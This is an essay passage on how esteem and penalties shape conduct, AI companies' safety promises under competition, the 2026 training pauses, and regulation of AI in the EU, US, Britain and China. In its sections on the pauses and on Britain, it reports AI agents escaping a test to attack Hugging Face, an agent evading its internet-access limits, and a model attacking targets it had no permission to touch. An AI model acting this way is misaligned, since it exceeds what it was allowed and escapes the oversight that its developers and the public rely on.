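The wish for admiration can also make people behave better when others can see what they do. In *The Economy of Esteem* (2004), the economist Geoffrey Brennan and the philosopher Philip Pettit call this an "intangible hand" that works alongside markets and the law. It has an advantage over fines and sanctions, because people form a low opinion of a cheat without any effort, while someone has to take the trouble to impose a fine and everyone would rather leave that to somebody else.

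Alan Gerber, Donald Green and Christopher Larimer tested how much neighbours' opinions affect turnout before a 2006 election in Michigan. They sent some households a letter that listed which of their neighbours had voted in the past and promised an updated list after the election. People who didn't vote faced no penalty beyond their neighbours' disapproval. Turnout was 37.8% in households that received the letter and 29.7% in those that received none.

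Esteem improves conduct only when others can see it and admire the right things. Germ warfare became shameful, but the Soviet Union kept its programme in secret. Vain executives may respond similarly. Ozgen, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *CEO Characteristics and Corporate Social Responsibility and Irresponsibility*, pooled 420 studies and found that companies with more narcissistic chief executives tended to score higher on both social responsibility and irresponsibility. The doubts about measuring narcissism apply here too, but the pattern fits people who care more about praise than about doing good.

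Vanity's effect on a new technology depends largely on whose esteem its developers want. If engineers and investors admire whoever is first, vanity will speed up a race. A public, independent ranking of companies' safety records could give vain executives something else to compete for, provided that they can't raise their rank by hiding accidents.

### When penalties weaken good motives

Hume's advice to design rules for knaves assumes that such rules do no harm to honest people. The economist Samuel Bowles disputes this, and his best-known evidence comes from an experiment by Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini (2000) at ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. Parents sometimes collected their children late, and a teacher had to wait with them. After observing for four weeks, the researchers had six centres introduce a fine of ten shekels, about $3, for parents who were more than ten minutes late.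 Late arrivals at those centres roughly doubled over the following weeks, while little changed at the other four. They remained at the higher level after the centres dropped the fine.

One explanation is that parents had felt an obligation to the teacher, but now thought they were buying extra childcare at a low price. Gneezy and Rustichini also suggested an explanation based on self-interest. Parents had not known what would happen if they were often late, and they inferred from the fine that the worst was $3. Under either explanation, a larger fine might have worked.

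Bowles gives a similar example from Boston, where firefighters had unlimited paid sick leave until 2001. The fire commissioner then limited it to 15 days a year and docked the pay of anyone who took more. About ten times as many firefighters called in sick over Christmas and New Year as in the year before.

Ten day-care centres and one fire department are too few to show how often penalties backfire, and many penalties work, including the fines in Fehr and Gächter's experiment. Bowles himself cites Ireland's small tax on plastic bags, which cut their use by more than 90% within weeks in 2002. The government had explained beforehand that the bags were a public nuisance, so the tax reinforced a moral message instead of replacing it. Penalties can also do less damage where good customs have already broken down, as among Gujarat's auditors, who became more honest when their pay depended on it.

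A regulator of dangerous technology risks setting a fine that is too small to deter a company but large enough to make managers feel they have paid for the breach. If skipping a safety test gains a company $50 million and the fine is $5 million, managers who treat the fine as a price will skip the test. Engineers who had thought of testing as a duty may then find it harder to object.

### Whether bad outcomes need bad motives

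Even a little concern for others would be enough to solve some collective action problems. In the earlier example of ten countries, a country that holds back gives up 5 and gains 2 in safety, while the other nine gain a total of 18. A selfish country would not hold back. But a country that gave the others' safety just over a sixth of the weight it gave its own would, since at exactly a sixth the gains equal the loss (2 + 18/6 = 5).

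In a technology race, concern for others can increase the risk of disaster. Suppose a developer working alone has a 30% chance of causing a disaster. If two developers race, both take less care, and whichever wins has a 35% chance. Each overestimates its own care and believes its chance would be only 20% if it won the race. If it stays out, it expects a 30% risk from its rival. If it joins and has an even chance of winning, it expects a 27.5% risk, the average of 20% and 35%. Both developers therefore join to make the world safer, and the risk rises to 35%.

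The people in this example are overconfident, as capable people often are, but they are not greedy or malicious. The founders of OpenAI reasoned about Google in much the same way. Laboratory results also suggest that circumstances can matter more than character. Milinski and colleagues chose representatives at random, yet the representatives contributed less than people who acted for themselves. In Fernández Domingos and Han's race experiment, a player's general appetite for risk did not predict unsafe moves.

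Replacing ambitious people with modest ones would therefore not be enough to stop a race. Rotblat's departure did not delay the bomb, because the project had other physicists. Character matters more when one person can act unchecked, as Stanislav Petrov could when he judged the warning of an American attack to be false. It also matters at the start of a project, when a few founders decide who will be able to stop it.

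## AI companies' promises under competition

Founders can use public promises to try to constrain what they and their company do later. A voluntary commitment is a public promise about safety that no law requires a company to keep. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, have made many such commitments since 2023. Competition has given them strong reasons to break some, so their record is the closest thing we have to a test of whether rivals will restrain themselves without a law.

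### Scoring the early promises

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight commitments at the White House, and nine more joined later. They promised, for example, to let outsiders test their models and to protect model weights, the numbers learned in training that a thief would need to copy a model. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues used public evidence to score all 16 companies against detailed criteria based on the commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was only a little over half. On protecting weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

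A zero means the researchers found no public evidence, which is different from finding bad security. Companies have good reason to keep the details of their defences secret. But a company risks little by breaking a promise if outsiders can't tell whether it was kept.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, later 20, agreed to publish safety frameworks by February 2025 defining the level of risk they considered intolerable. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that level. Twelve companies published a framework. One of them, Elon Musk's xAI, produced a draft on time and promised a final version within three months, but took about six.

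*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), by Lily Stelling and colleagues, scored 12 frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Most companies had set no numerical limit on acceptable risk and had not said how capable a model would have to be before they paused. The scores measure only the documents, so a careless company with a well-written framework would outscore a careful company with a vague one.

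The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that called for a pause in AI development in 2023, publishes the AI Safety Index. For the December 2025 edition, a panel of outside experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators, using public documents and the companies' answers to a questionnaire. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The other five, which included Meta, xAI and DeepSeek, received a D or D−. No company scored above a D for its plans to control AI far more capable than people. A campaigning group chose the criteria and the panel, so the differences between companies' grades are probably more informative than the low grades.

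### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI's April 2025 revision of its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, allows the company to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the danger had changed and that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully add to the overall risk. It would also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stricter than the rival's. Anthropic had included a similar clause in its own policy six months earlier, reasoning that its model would add little risk if a rival's unprotected model was already available.

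Once a competitor has released an unprotected model, a company can soundly reason that relaxing its own safeguards would add little risk, but it is dangerous for a whole industry to reason this way. Suppose the first unprotected model adds 5 percentage points to the yearly risk of a disaster, and each further one adds 1 point. Each of four other companies can truthfully say that relaxing its safeguards would add only a fifth as much risk as the first company did. If all four relax them, the added risk rises from 5 points to 9, even though only the first company acted recklessly.

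In 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training more capable models if its safety measures could not keep up. It dropped that promise when it revised its policy in February 2026. Semafor and Transformer reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic now publishes a roadmap of safety goals and regular risk reports instead.

Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others went on, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do useful safety research. It had hoped that rivals and governments would have adopted similar rules by then, but most had not. In Gan's model of the race, a single company that slows down achieves little, which supports the argument. But the argument was just as true in 2023. A promise to pause is useful only if it holds when rivals are close behind,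 and Anthropic withdrew its promise as they drew close.

The goals that replaced the promise are easier to meet. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes one from February 2026, which was to build an internal method of finding ways around the company's safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. The method had to do at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders Anthropic paid to find such flaws. Anthropic reported success in October 2026, ahead of its January 2027 deadline. The work is useful, but Anthropic set the goal and judged the result itself, and reaching the goal did not require the company to fall behind competitors.

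### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI paused frontier training efforts the following month and moved resources to safety. OpenAI said it stopped one kind of training for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August.

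It paused again in September, this time stopping training and evaluation of its most capable models, after an agent in training got around the limits on its internet access. OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that in internal tests the model had not reliably kept to the tasks it was authorised to do. Cancelling a product is stronger evidence of restraint than pausing a training run, because customers and investors can see that the product never arrived.

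Pressure also came from inside the companies. Some researchers resigned and issued warnings, and employees wrote a letter on pacing. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told staff he might seek a voluntary pause with rival laboratories. At the same time, OpenAI was so short of computing capacity that it stopped accepting new customers for its $200 subscription. A pause in training may therefore have been easier for OpenAI than when demand was lower, since it could use the freed computers to serve customers.

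On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for the whole industry to slow down. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about dangerous behaviour from the simpler models of the time. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and because the attack on Hugging Face suggested what a more capable group of agents might do. He feared that within six to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it studying current models.

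He proposed that developers first give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, much as some banks have supervisors working on their premises. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and their governments would seek agreement with countries such as China. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

### What Anthropic did and what it asked for

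Amodei published the second part on 30 November. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay, and that it would last longer if he was not satisfied by January. The company had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

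| Principle | What Anthropic says it is doing | What Amodei wants the law to require |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Assessing the risks of training and internal use | Assessments before training and internal use as well as before release |
| Testing and auditing | Letting METR assess its models and safety practices | Tests by government agencies or licensed outsiders, with a power to block dangerous models |
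| Embedded evaluators | Working with evaluators inside the company | Employee-like access at every frontier developer |
| Limit on self-improvement | Waiting 14 days before a new frontier model helps to build the next | A wait of 60 to 90 days |
| Pacing | Delaying pretraining by at least six weeks | A power to stop training or use when capabilities pass a threshold and safeguards have not kept up |

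Amodei admits that voluntary steps are not enough. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), he argues that a single company breaking its promises could endanger the public. Anthropic's policy change in February shows how easily even a company that takes pride in its caution can go back on its promises.

The six-week delay is meaningful, though smaller than it sounds. Amodei writes that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so six weeks would use up half of a three-month lead. But *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) points out that smaller-scale research has continued and will recover some of the lost time. However, Anthropic has also moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' capabilities to alignment, security and monitoring, and is moving more than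 100 others. A reader commenting on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) noted that this is also a real sacrifice, which a count of weeks leaves out.

### OpenAI's reply

Hours later Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. It proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people, even if it shares human values, because people might not be able to control a system they can't understand. The limits would rise as safety methods and human abilities improved. To pass each one, a developer would have to show adequate safeguards, and the first test would be whether people could still monitor what its models were doing.

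OpenAI wants to set these limits partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Perplexity is the reciprocal of the average probability (strictly, the geometric mean) that a model gives to each correct next word. A model that gives every correct word a 25% chance has a perplexity of 4, and one that gives it a 50% chance has a perplexity of 2, so lower scores are better. OpenAI has promised to publish its own scores over time, even though they would help competitors judge its progress.

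A shared measure would be valuable, because researchers can set a threshold only on something they can count, but this one has serious flaws. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has conceded that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories. It also misses the gains that models make by reasoning step by step. Outsiders can't check OpenAI's scores, since they come from its internal code. The proposal doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would enforce it or what would happen to a company that broke it. Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" in a post that NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) quotes.

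The two plans differ mainly in who decides. OpenAI would rely on standards agreed among laboratories, while Amodei would give the final word to the law. OpenAI's experience supports Amodei's plan. The company said that the September pause had come at a "real competitive cost" and that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards. A company in that position cannot tell whether others will match its restraint or whether it will just fall behind.

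### Whether good practices spread

Amodei's case for building AI carefully, instead of leaving it to others, depends partly on what he calls a "race to the top", in which companies copy each other's good practices. His main example is hiring. He says many recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few do, he says, the other companies "almost without fail" take more interest in the practice.

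This is plausible, since skilled researchers are scarce and several companies want each of them. But Amodei names none of the practices and gives no dates or numbers, and he has an interest in the conclusion. Recruits may also exaggerate. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI in the newsletter thezvi, worries that candidates praise a practice to fit in at Anthropic, and so give other companies a false idea of how much the practice matters to recruits.

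Anthropic published its safety policy in September 2023, OpenAI followed within three months and Google DeepMind within eight. The two may have been copying Anthropic, but the British government had also asked companies for such policies before its summit that November. The pledge on embedded evaluators is a clearer example of copying, because Altman promised within days to match it. Hiring pressure can hardly have had an effect that quickly, so public alarm over the summer's incidents is a more likely cause. The White House Accord later recommended similar access for other companies. Yet Mowshowitz finds that neither laboratory has given evaluators the full access of an employee, partly because both have trade secrets to protect.

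Stelling and colleagues' scores suggest that companies are far from copying all of each other's good practices. A company that adopted every good practice found in any of the 12 frameworks would have scored 52%, but the best company scored 35%. Companies can copy bad practices too. Anthropic's clause about relaxing safeguards came six months before OpenAI's, but as with the safety policies, the order doesn't prove that OpenAI copied Anthropic.

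Practices probably spread most easily when they take little effort and recruits can see them. Publishing a safety policy meets both conditions, while pausing means losing months of work, and Anthropic, which made the promise to pause famous, dropped it. Amodei acknowledges that a company can do more to raise its competitors' standards when it is in the lead, but that staying in the lead also speeds up the field.

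### Too little, or too convenient

Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a nonprofit, is among the safety experts who think Amodei's plan is too weak. He told TechCrunch that nothing in it would stop AI progress from accelerating dramatically, as Common Dreams reports. Arithmetic supports him on the 14-day wait, because even if no model could help build its successor until the wait was over, a company could still produce up to 26 generations a year, far more than any does now. A 90-day wait would allow about four. That would be a real limit if AI begins to improve itself very quickly, but it would do less to slow today's pace, which is already rising. METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help.

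Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, of the AI Futures Project, object that nobody knows how to tell reliably whether a new model is dangerous, so testing models one by one could end with companies carrying on as before "but now with a stamp of approval". If they are right, better auditors would not help much, and the case for longer delays or a ban would be stronger. Amodei would answer that developers need the extra time to improve the tests.

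Other critics doubt the motive. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that when Amodei first called for a slowdown, Anthropic was ahead of its rivals and preparing to sell shares. The company went public on 19 November, raising $81.3 billion, according to UA.News, and the second essay came 11 days later. The leading company has reason to favor a slowdown that applies equally to everyone, because the company would keep its lead. But that motive does not explain the six-week delay, which applied only to Anthropic and gave its rivals time to catch up.

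Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* makes the sharpest criticism of the delay, arguing that outsiders had not seen the original date in November and will not see the new one. Anthropic had already told investors in its prospectus of 26 October that it had delayed a new model by more than a month, so the essay presented a previously disclosed delay as a new act of leadership. Anthropic also kept releasing products, including two new frontier models on 9 November. The Bulgarian report *Страх от загуба на контрол* similarly notes that both companies kept releasing advanced models after September, explaining that they meant to moderate the pace, not to stop.

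The prospectus also helps Anthropic, as Tech Trenches concedes. A company can face legal penalties for a false statement to investors, and the statement about the delay appeared among the risks that might make the shares less attractive. It is therefore better evidence that the delay happened than anything in the essay, though it can't show whether the delay made the next model safer.

### Checking restraint from outside

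We know about the pauses of 2026 mostly because the companies announced them. Companies have less reason to announce a test they skipped or a date they brought forward, so the public record probably makes them look more careful than they are. The record is also very short. A company that kept its costly promises only 70% of the time would still have about a 34% chance of keeping three in a row (0.7³).

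OpenAI deserves some credit for stopping after its own agents had done something alarming, but a company that waits for an alarming incident is relying on the first one being survivable. Anthropic's delay is the better example of foresight because it came before any accident with the model in question. Anthropic has also had incidents of its own, though less severe than OpenAI's, and it was able to wait because it was at or near the front of the field.

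Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has yet faced the hardest case, in which a rival is about to take a lasting lead and holding back might mean losing permanently. Anthropic's February 2026 policy describes roughly what the company would do in that case, and OpenAI's 2025 clause allows it to do the same.

Evaluators inside a company could at least establish the simpler facts, such as when training stopped, when it resumed and what changed in between. If they were free to publish those dates, Anthropic's rivals would not have to rely on its own account in January.

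## Governments' regulation of AI

A company's managers can withdraw a promise whenever they choose, but only a legislature or a court can remove a law. We can judge an AI law by four measures: how long it took to take effect after it was proposed, whether lawmakers weakened it during that time, whether anyone enforces it, and whether it covers the dangers that have appeared. The last measure is hard to meet because lawmakers wrote most AI laws with products on sale in mind, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were still in testing at OpenAI.

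### The European Union

The European Commission, the EU's executive body, proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The draft regulated AI by use, with the strictest duties for "high-risk" uses such as screening job applicants. It had no separate rules for the general-purpose models that now power chatbots and agents. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, the European Parliament and the member states added duties for the makers of such models, and the Act became law in August 2024.

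The Commission could not enforce those duties until 2 August 2026. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) explains that makers of the most advanced models must address risks of large-scale harm, including biological incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion, which is too much for managers to accept as the cost of skipping a safety test. In extreme cases the Commission can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

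The duties for high-risk uses were also due to start in August 2026. An amendment called the AI Omnibus postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The Commission proposed the delay in November 2025 because the technical standards that companies need were not ready. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* points out that the delay does not affect the powers over general-purpose models. The EU took more than three years to pass the original Act but less than nine months to pass the amendment. The difference suggests that the EU can move quickly when governments and companies want the same thing, although a postponement is also easier to draft than a new law.

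The amendment also banned, from 2 December 2026, AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit images of people without their consent. In January the Commission had opened an investigation into the social network X after such images, made with its AI tool Grok, appeared there. Lawmakers therefore banned a new harm within a year of a scandal, but postponed rules against harms that had not caused one.

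The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August, about six weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. One went to developers of advanced models and covered security, outside testing and monitoring. OpenAI and Anthropic were among the companies contacted, the Swiss news agency AWP reports in *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not joined informal talks with the office. The duty to publish summaries had applied to new models for a year, but many companies evidently did little about it until they could be fined. Makers of older models have until August 2027 to comply.

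Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that supervision before August was "very cooperative". He saw this at first hand because he represents AI companies in their dealings with the office. The requests for information are more serious, since a company can be fined for a misleading answer, but they are only a first step towards a formal case.

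Whether the AI Office can go much further depends on its staff. It gained 38 people for the start of enforcement, according to KIRO 7's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*. Lawfare cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for general-purpose models alone by 2030. The Commission is also building secure facilities for testing advanced models. These could matter more than the number of staff, because a regulator that runs its own tests doesn't have to rely on what a developer tells it.

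### American states and preemption

Congress has passed no general law on AI safety, but some states have acted. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents. New York's similar law takes effect in January 2027. Illinois requires safety audits, and in October California set up a process for validating AI auditors, according to *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Crowell & Moring.

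California's law has a gap in its reporting rules for the kind of danger that appeared in 2026. As passed, it counts a loss of control as a critical incident only if someone dies or is injured. A developer whose agents broke into another company's computers might not have to report the break-in, unless the model had also deceived the developer in a way that made a catastrophe more likely.

The White House and much of the industry want preemption, a national law or order that prevents states from making their own rules. David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, said that 50 different sets of rules would stifle innovation and endanger America's lead. Republicans tried twice in 2025 to freeze state AI laws for ten years. Broadband Breakfast's *California Rep. Calls for Guardrails as Preemption Fight Shapes AI Talks* (2025) reports that the Senate rejected the first attempt by 99 votes to one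 and that the second failed to get into the annual defence bill. In the same article, Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, said that he could accept preemption, but that state rules "can't simply be replaced with nothing".

Trump then tried to override state AI laws without Congress. In December 2025 he signed an executive order that, among other things, told the Commerce Department to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose AI laws the department considered onerous. An executive order can't repeal a state law, and several states threatened to sue. In March 2026 the White House again asked Congress to override state AI laws that the White House considered too burdensome, according to AP's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026).

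In June, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan offered a bargain that came closer to meeting Lieu's condition. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes their 269-page draft. States would lose the power to regulate how companies build AI, but could still regulate how people use it. In return, the largest developers would have to hire licensed auditors every six months and give them full access to records, staff and systems, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for each violation. Both the limit on states and the audit requirement would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them.

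Such a bargain might have made the country safer than state laws alone do, since California's and New York's laws rely mainly on disclosure. But Congress did not pass it before the November elections. The many veto points in Washington have so far blocked both a national safety law and a national ban on state ones.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, 11 weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, Trump signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Trump has told federal agencies to use "super intelligence" as their term for AI. Each company agreed to four things:

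- controls that monitor its models during training and use, including whether they hack into other systems
- an internal team that checks these controls and fixes problems
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports of both

The accord does well on speed and coverage. Unlike most laws, it applies during training, so it covers the kind of failure that occurred in July. Its weakness is enforcement. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it creates no new regulatory requirements. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it names no common auditor or testing method. A company can therefore choose and pay its own auditor, as the polluting plants in Gujarat did. The accord also doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI, so Gan expects the race to continue at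 the same pace.

The accord, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), says only that "it may make sense" to turn its steps into law as the technology develops. Delaying legislation also creates a legal risk for the companies, because they promised to meet regularly to agree on standards, and plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits accusing AI companies of coordinating to slow development. A law could require the same restraint from every company without competitors having to agree on it among themselves.

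### The elections and the bills for 2027

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November, according to Associated Press race calls (NPR, *Democrats win full control of Congress*, 2026). By 1 December they had at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

An exit poll found that 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, and voters approved more than 40 local measures to restrict data centres. These results may overstate voters' concern about AI catastrophe, because people are more likely to call an issue important when a pollster names it, and many objections to data centres are about electricity bills. NPR attributes the Democrats' win to the cost of living and perceived corruption, and AP's *Democrats win the US House and Senate* adds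 the Iran war. Still, politicians respond to what they think won an election, and several winners campaigned on AI.

Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists the main proposals. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that Congress doesn't pass before January.

- **The FRONTIER Act**, which Obernolte introduced in June with support from both parties, would require independent audits and incident reports. It would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed "an imminent catastrophic risk".
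- **The AI Kill Switch Act**, which Lieu plans to push for, would require developers to be able to shut their systems down, and let the Homeland Security Secretary order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents.
- **The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act**, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would bar the release of superintelligence and pause advanced development until a new federal agency existed.

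The first two would cover the danger of July 2026 directly, because they reach systems that a company has not released.

Democrats' AI proposals will be hard to pass. Trump has promised to become "Mr. Veto". Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so even a united Democratic party would need four Republicans. Overriding a veto in a full Congress would take 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* (2026) adds that Democrats disagree about licensing and liability. It predicts hearings and investigations first, and says many proposals may not become law before the 2028 election. The new majority can at least block federal preemption, which would leave state AI laws in force, and it can question executives under oath without the president's approval.

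### Britain and China

Britain relies on testing that companies agree to. Its AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, has some of the most capable evaluators of any government. The Next Web reported in September 2026 that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, with the company's filters against cyberattacks switched off. In 29.2% of simulated runs, the model attacked targets it had no permission to touch, without being asked to, compared with 6.3% for an earlier OpenAI model.

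The institute can tell a company and the public about such a result, but it can't forbid a release. OpenAI began supplying Astra to customers 25 days before the findings appeared, though with the filters on. The institute also can't require timely disclosure. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul pledge by releasing a model before it published details of its safety tests. The government promised binding rules for the most powerful models in 2024, but its AI update of September 2026 listed no bill to introduce them. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive law and a single regulator.

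China has regulated AI faster, publishing draft rules for generative AI in April 2023 and bringing the final version into force that August. Companies whose services could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. Later rules require labels on AI-generated content and, since July 2026, restrict AI that imitates human companions. The South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance and Alibaba planned to disable some of their humanlike agents before those restrictions began, which suggests companies expect the state to enforce them.

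But Chinese regulators have concentrated on political content and social stability. The 2023 rules exempt models that developers haven't offered to the public, so they wouldn't cover an accident inside a Chinese laboratory. China also regulates quickly partly because it has no courts, voters or opposition parties that could object to a bad rule, which means it can ban safe technology as quickly as dangerous technology.

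American and Chinese officials have begun to discuss the danger AI poses to both countries. After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue, with the next exchange due by November, Axios reported. The announcement set no limits on either country's AI. Such a channel can keep one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, but each side learns only what the other chooses to report, so neither can use it to verify the other's restraint. The United States and the Soviet Union likewise agreed on a hotline in 1963 but did not limit their nuclear arsenals until 1972.

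### Money and influence

OpenAI increased its spending on federal lobbying from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024, which is small for a company of its size. Political groups focused on AI raised far more. Leading the Future, a network of political committees that wants light national rules instead of state ones, raised $125 million from donors including Greg Brockman of OpenAI and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026). Public First Action, which supports stricter oversight, raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic.

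NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026) compares the results:

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light national rules | Stricter rules |
| Spending on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates who won | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |
| Prominent win | Defeat of Alex Bores, author of New York's AI law | Election of Scott Wiener, author of California's |
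| Prominent loss | A Senate race in South Carolina | Bores's primary |

The win rates are weak evidence of influence, because many of Leading the Future's candidates had safe seats and no record on AI. In the race against Bores, Leading the Future spent $8 million and Public First spent $15 million, and the side that spent less won. Both groups mostly withdrew before the general election. Only 5% of their direct spending went to contested general-election races, according to an analysis by The Intercept cited in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026). The donors spent more outside these groups. Andreessen and Horowitz gave $116 million over the election cycle, mainly to Republicans, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026), but most voters still chose Democrats.

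The text of particular bills is better evidence of influence than the election results.

| Bill | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| California | 2024: no release of a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm; ability to shut it down; yearly audits | 2025: published safety frameworks and incident reports; fines up to $1 million |
| New York | June 2025: no release if the risk was unreasonable; fines up to $10 million, then $30 million for repeat violations | Law as amended: no such ban on release; fines up to $1 million, then $3 million |
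| Obernolte and Trahan's federal proposals | June 2026: three-year freeze on state rules for building AI | November 2026: Trahan's rewrite would override only weaker state laws and add audits of self-improvement |

OpenAI, Google, Meta and many investors opposed California's 2024 bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Anthropic asked for changes and then said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. In both states the final law was closer to what the industry wanted. That fits Stigler's theory of regulation but doesn't meet Carpenter and Moss's standard of proof, since the governors had other reasons for their decisions. Newsom argued that the bill singled out expensive models and could miss smaller ones that were just as dangerous. Companies do not always get the changes they want, since the federal proposal became stricter after voters elected a new Congress. Lau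 and colleagues, citing Politico, report that Obernolte had not agreed to Trahan's version.

The European case is also mixed. According to documents that Time published in 2023, OpenAI had told EU officials that general-purpose systems like its own should not be classified as inherently high-risk. The final AI Act did not classify them as inherently high-risk. Late in the negotiations, France, Germany and Italy, two of which had promising AI start-ups, proposed that makers of general-purpose models regulate themselves through codes of conduct. The proposal failed, and the Act kept binding duties for these companies.

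Some officials also distrust companies that ask for regulation. In Paris in February 2025, Vice-President JD Vance said that when a dominant company asks for safety regulation, governments should consider whether the rules would benefit the public or the company. Andrew Ferguson, now chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, had warned in 2024 that hasty AI regulation would entrench the largest technology companies. In October 2025, David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to capture its regulators.

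Amodei replied that California's law exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, and that Anthropic had supported the exemption to protect start-ups. The federal draft of June 2026 used the same figure. Both measures therefore do little to keep small firms out, though the cost of audits would burden a mid-sized rival just above the threshold more than Anthropic or OpenAI.

When it announced its first advertisements, Leading the Future (2025) said it wanted a "smart, clear, and consistent national regulatory framework". A company operating in 50 states has a fair complaint about 50 sets of rules. But the group's first target was Bores, whose law applied only to the largest developers. Vance's question is also a good one to ask of companies that want fewer rules, because they benefit from preemption if Congress removes the state rules and puts nothing comparable in their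 place.

The contest between the two groups resembles the one in Becker's model, where rival interests limit each other's influence. The balance is fragile because both sides depend on money from AI. If Anthropic decided that strict rules no longer suited it, the side arguing for them would lose its largest donor.

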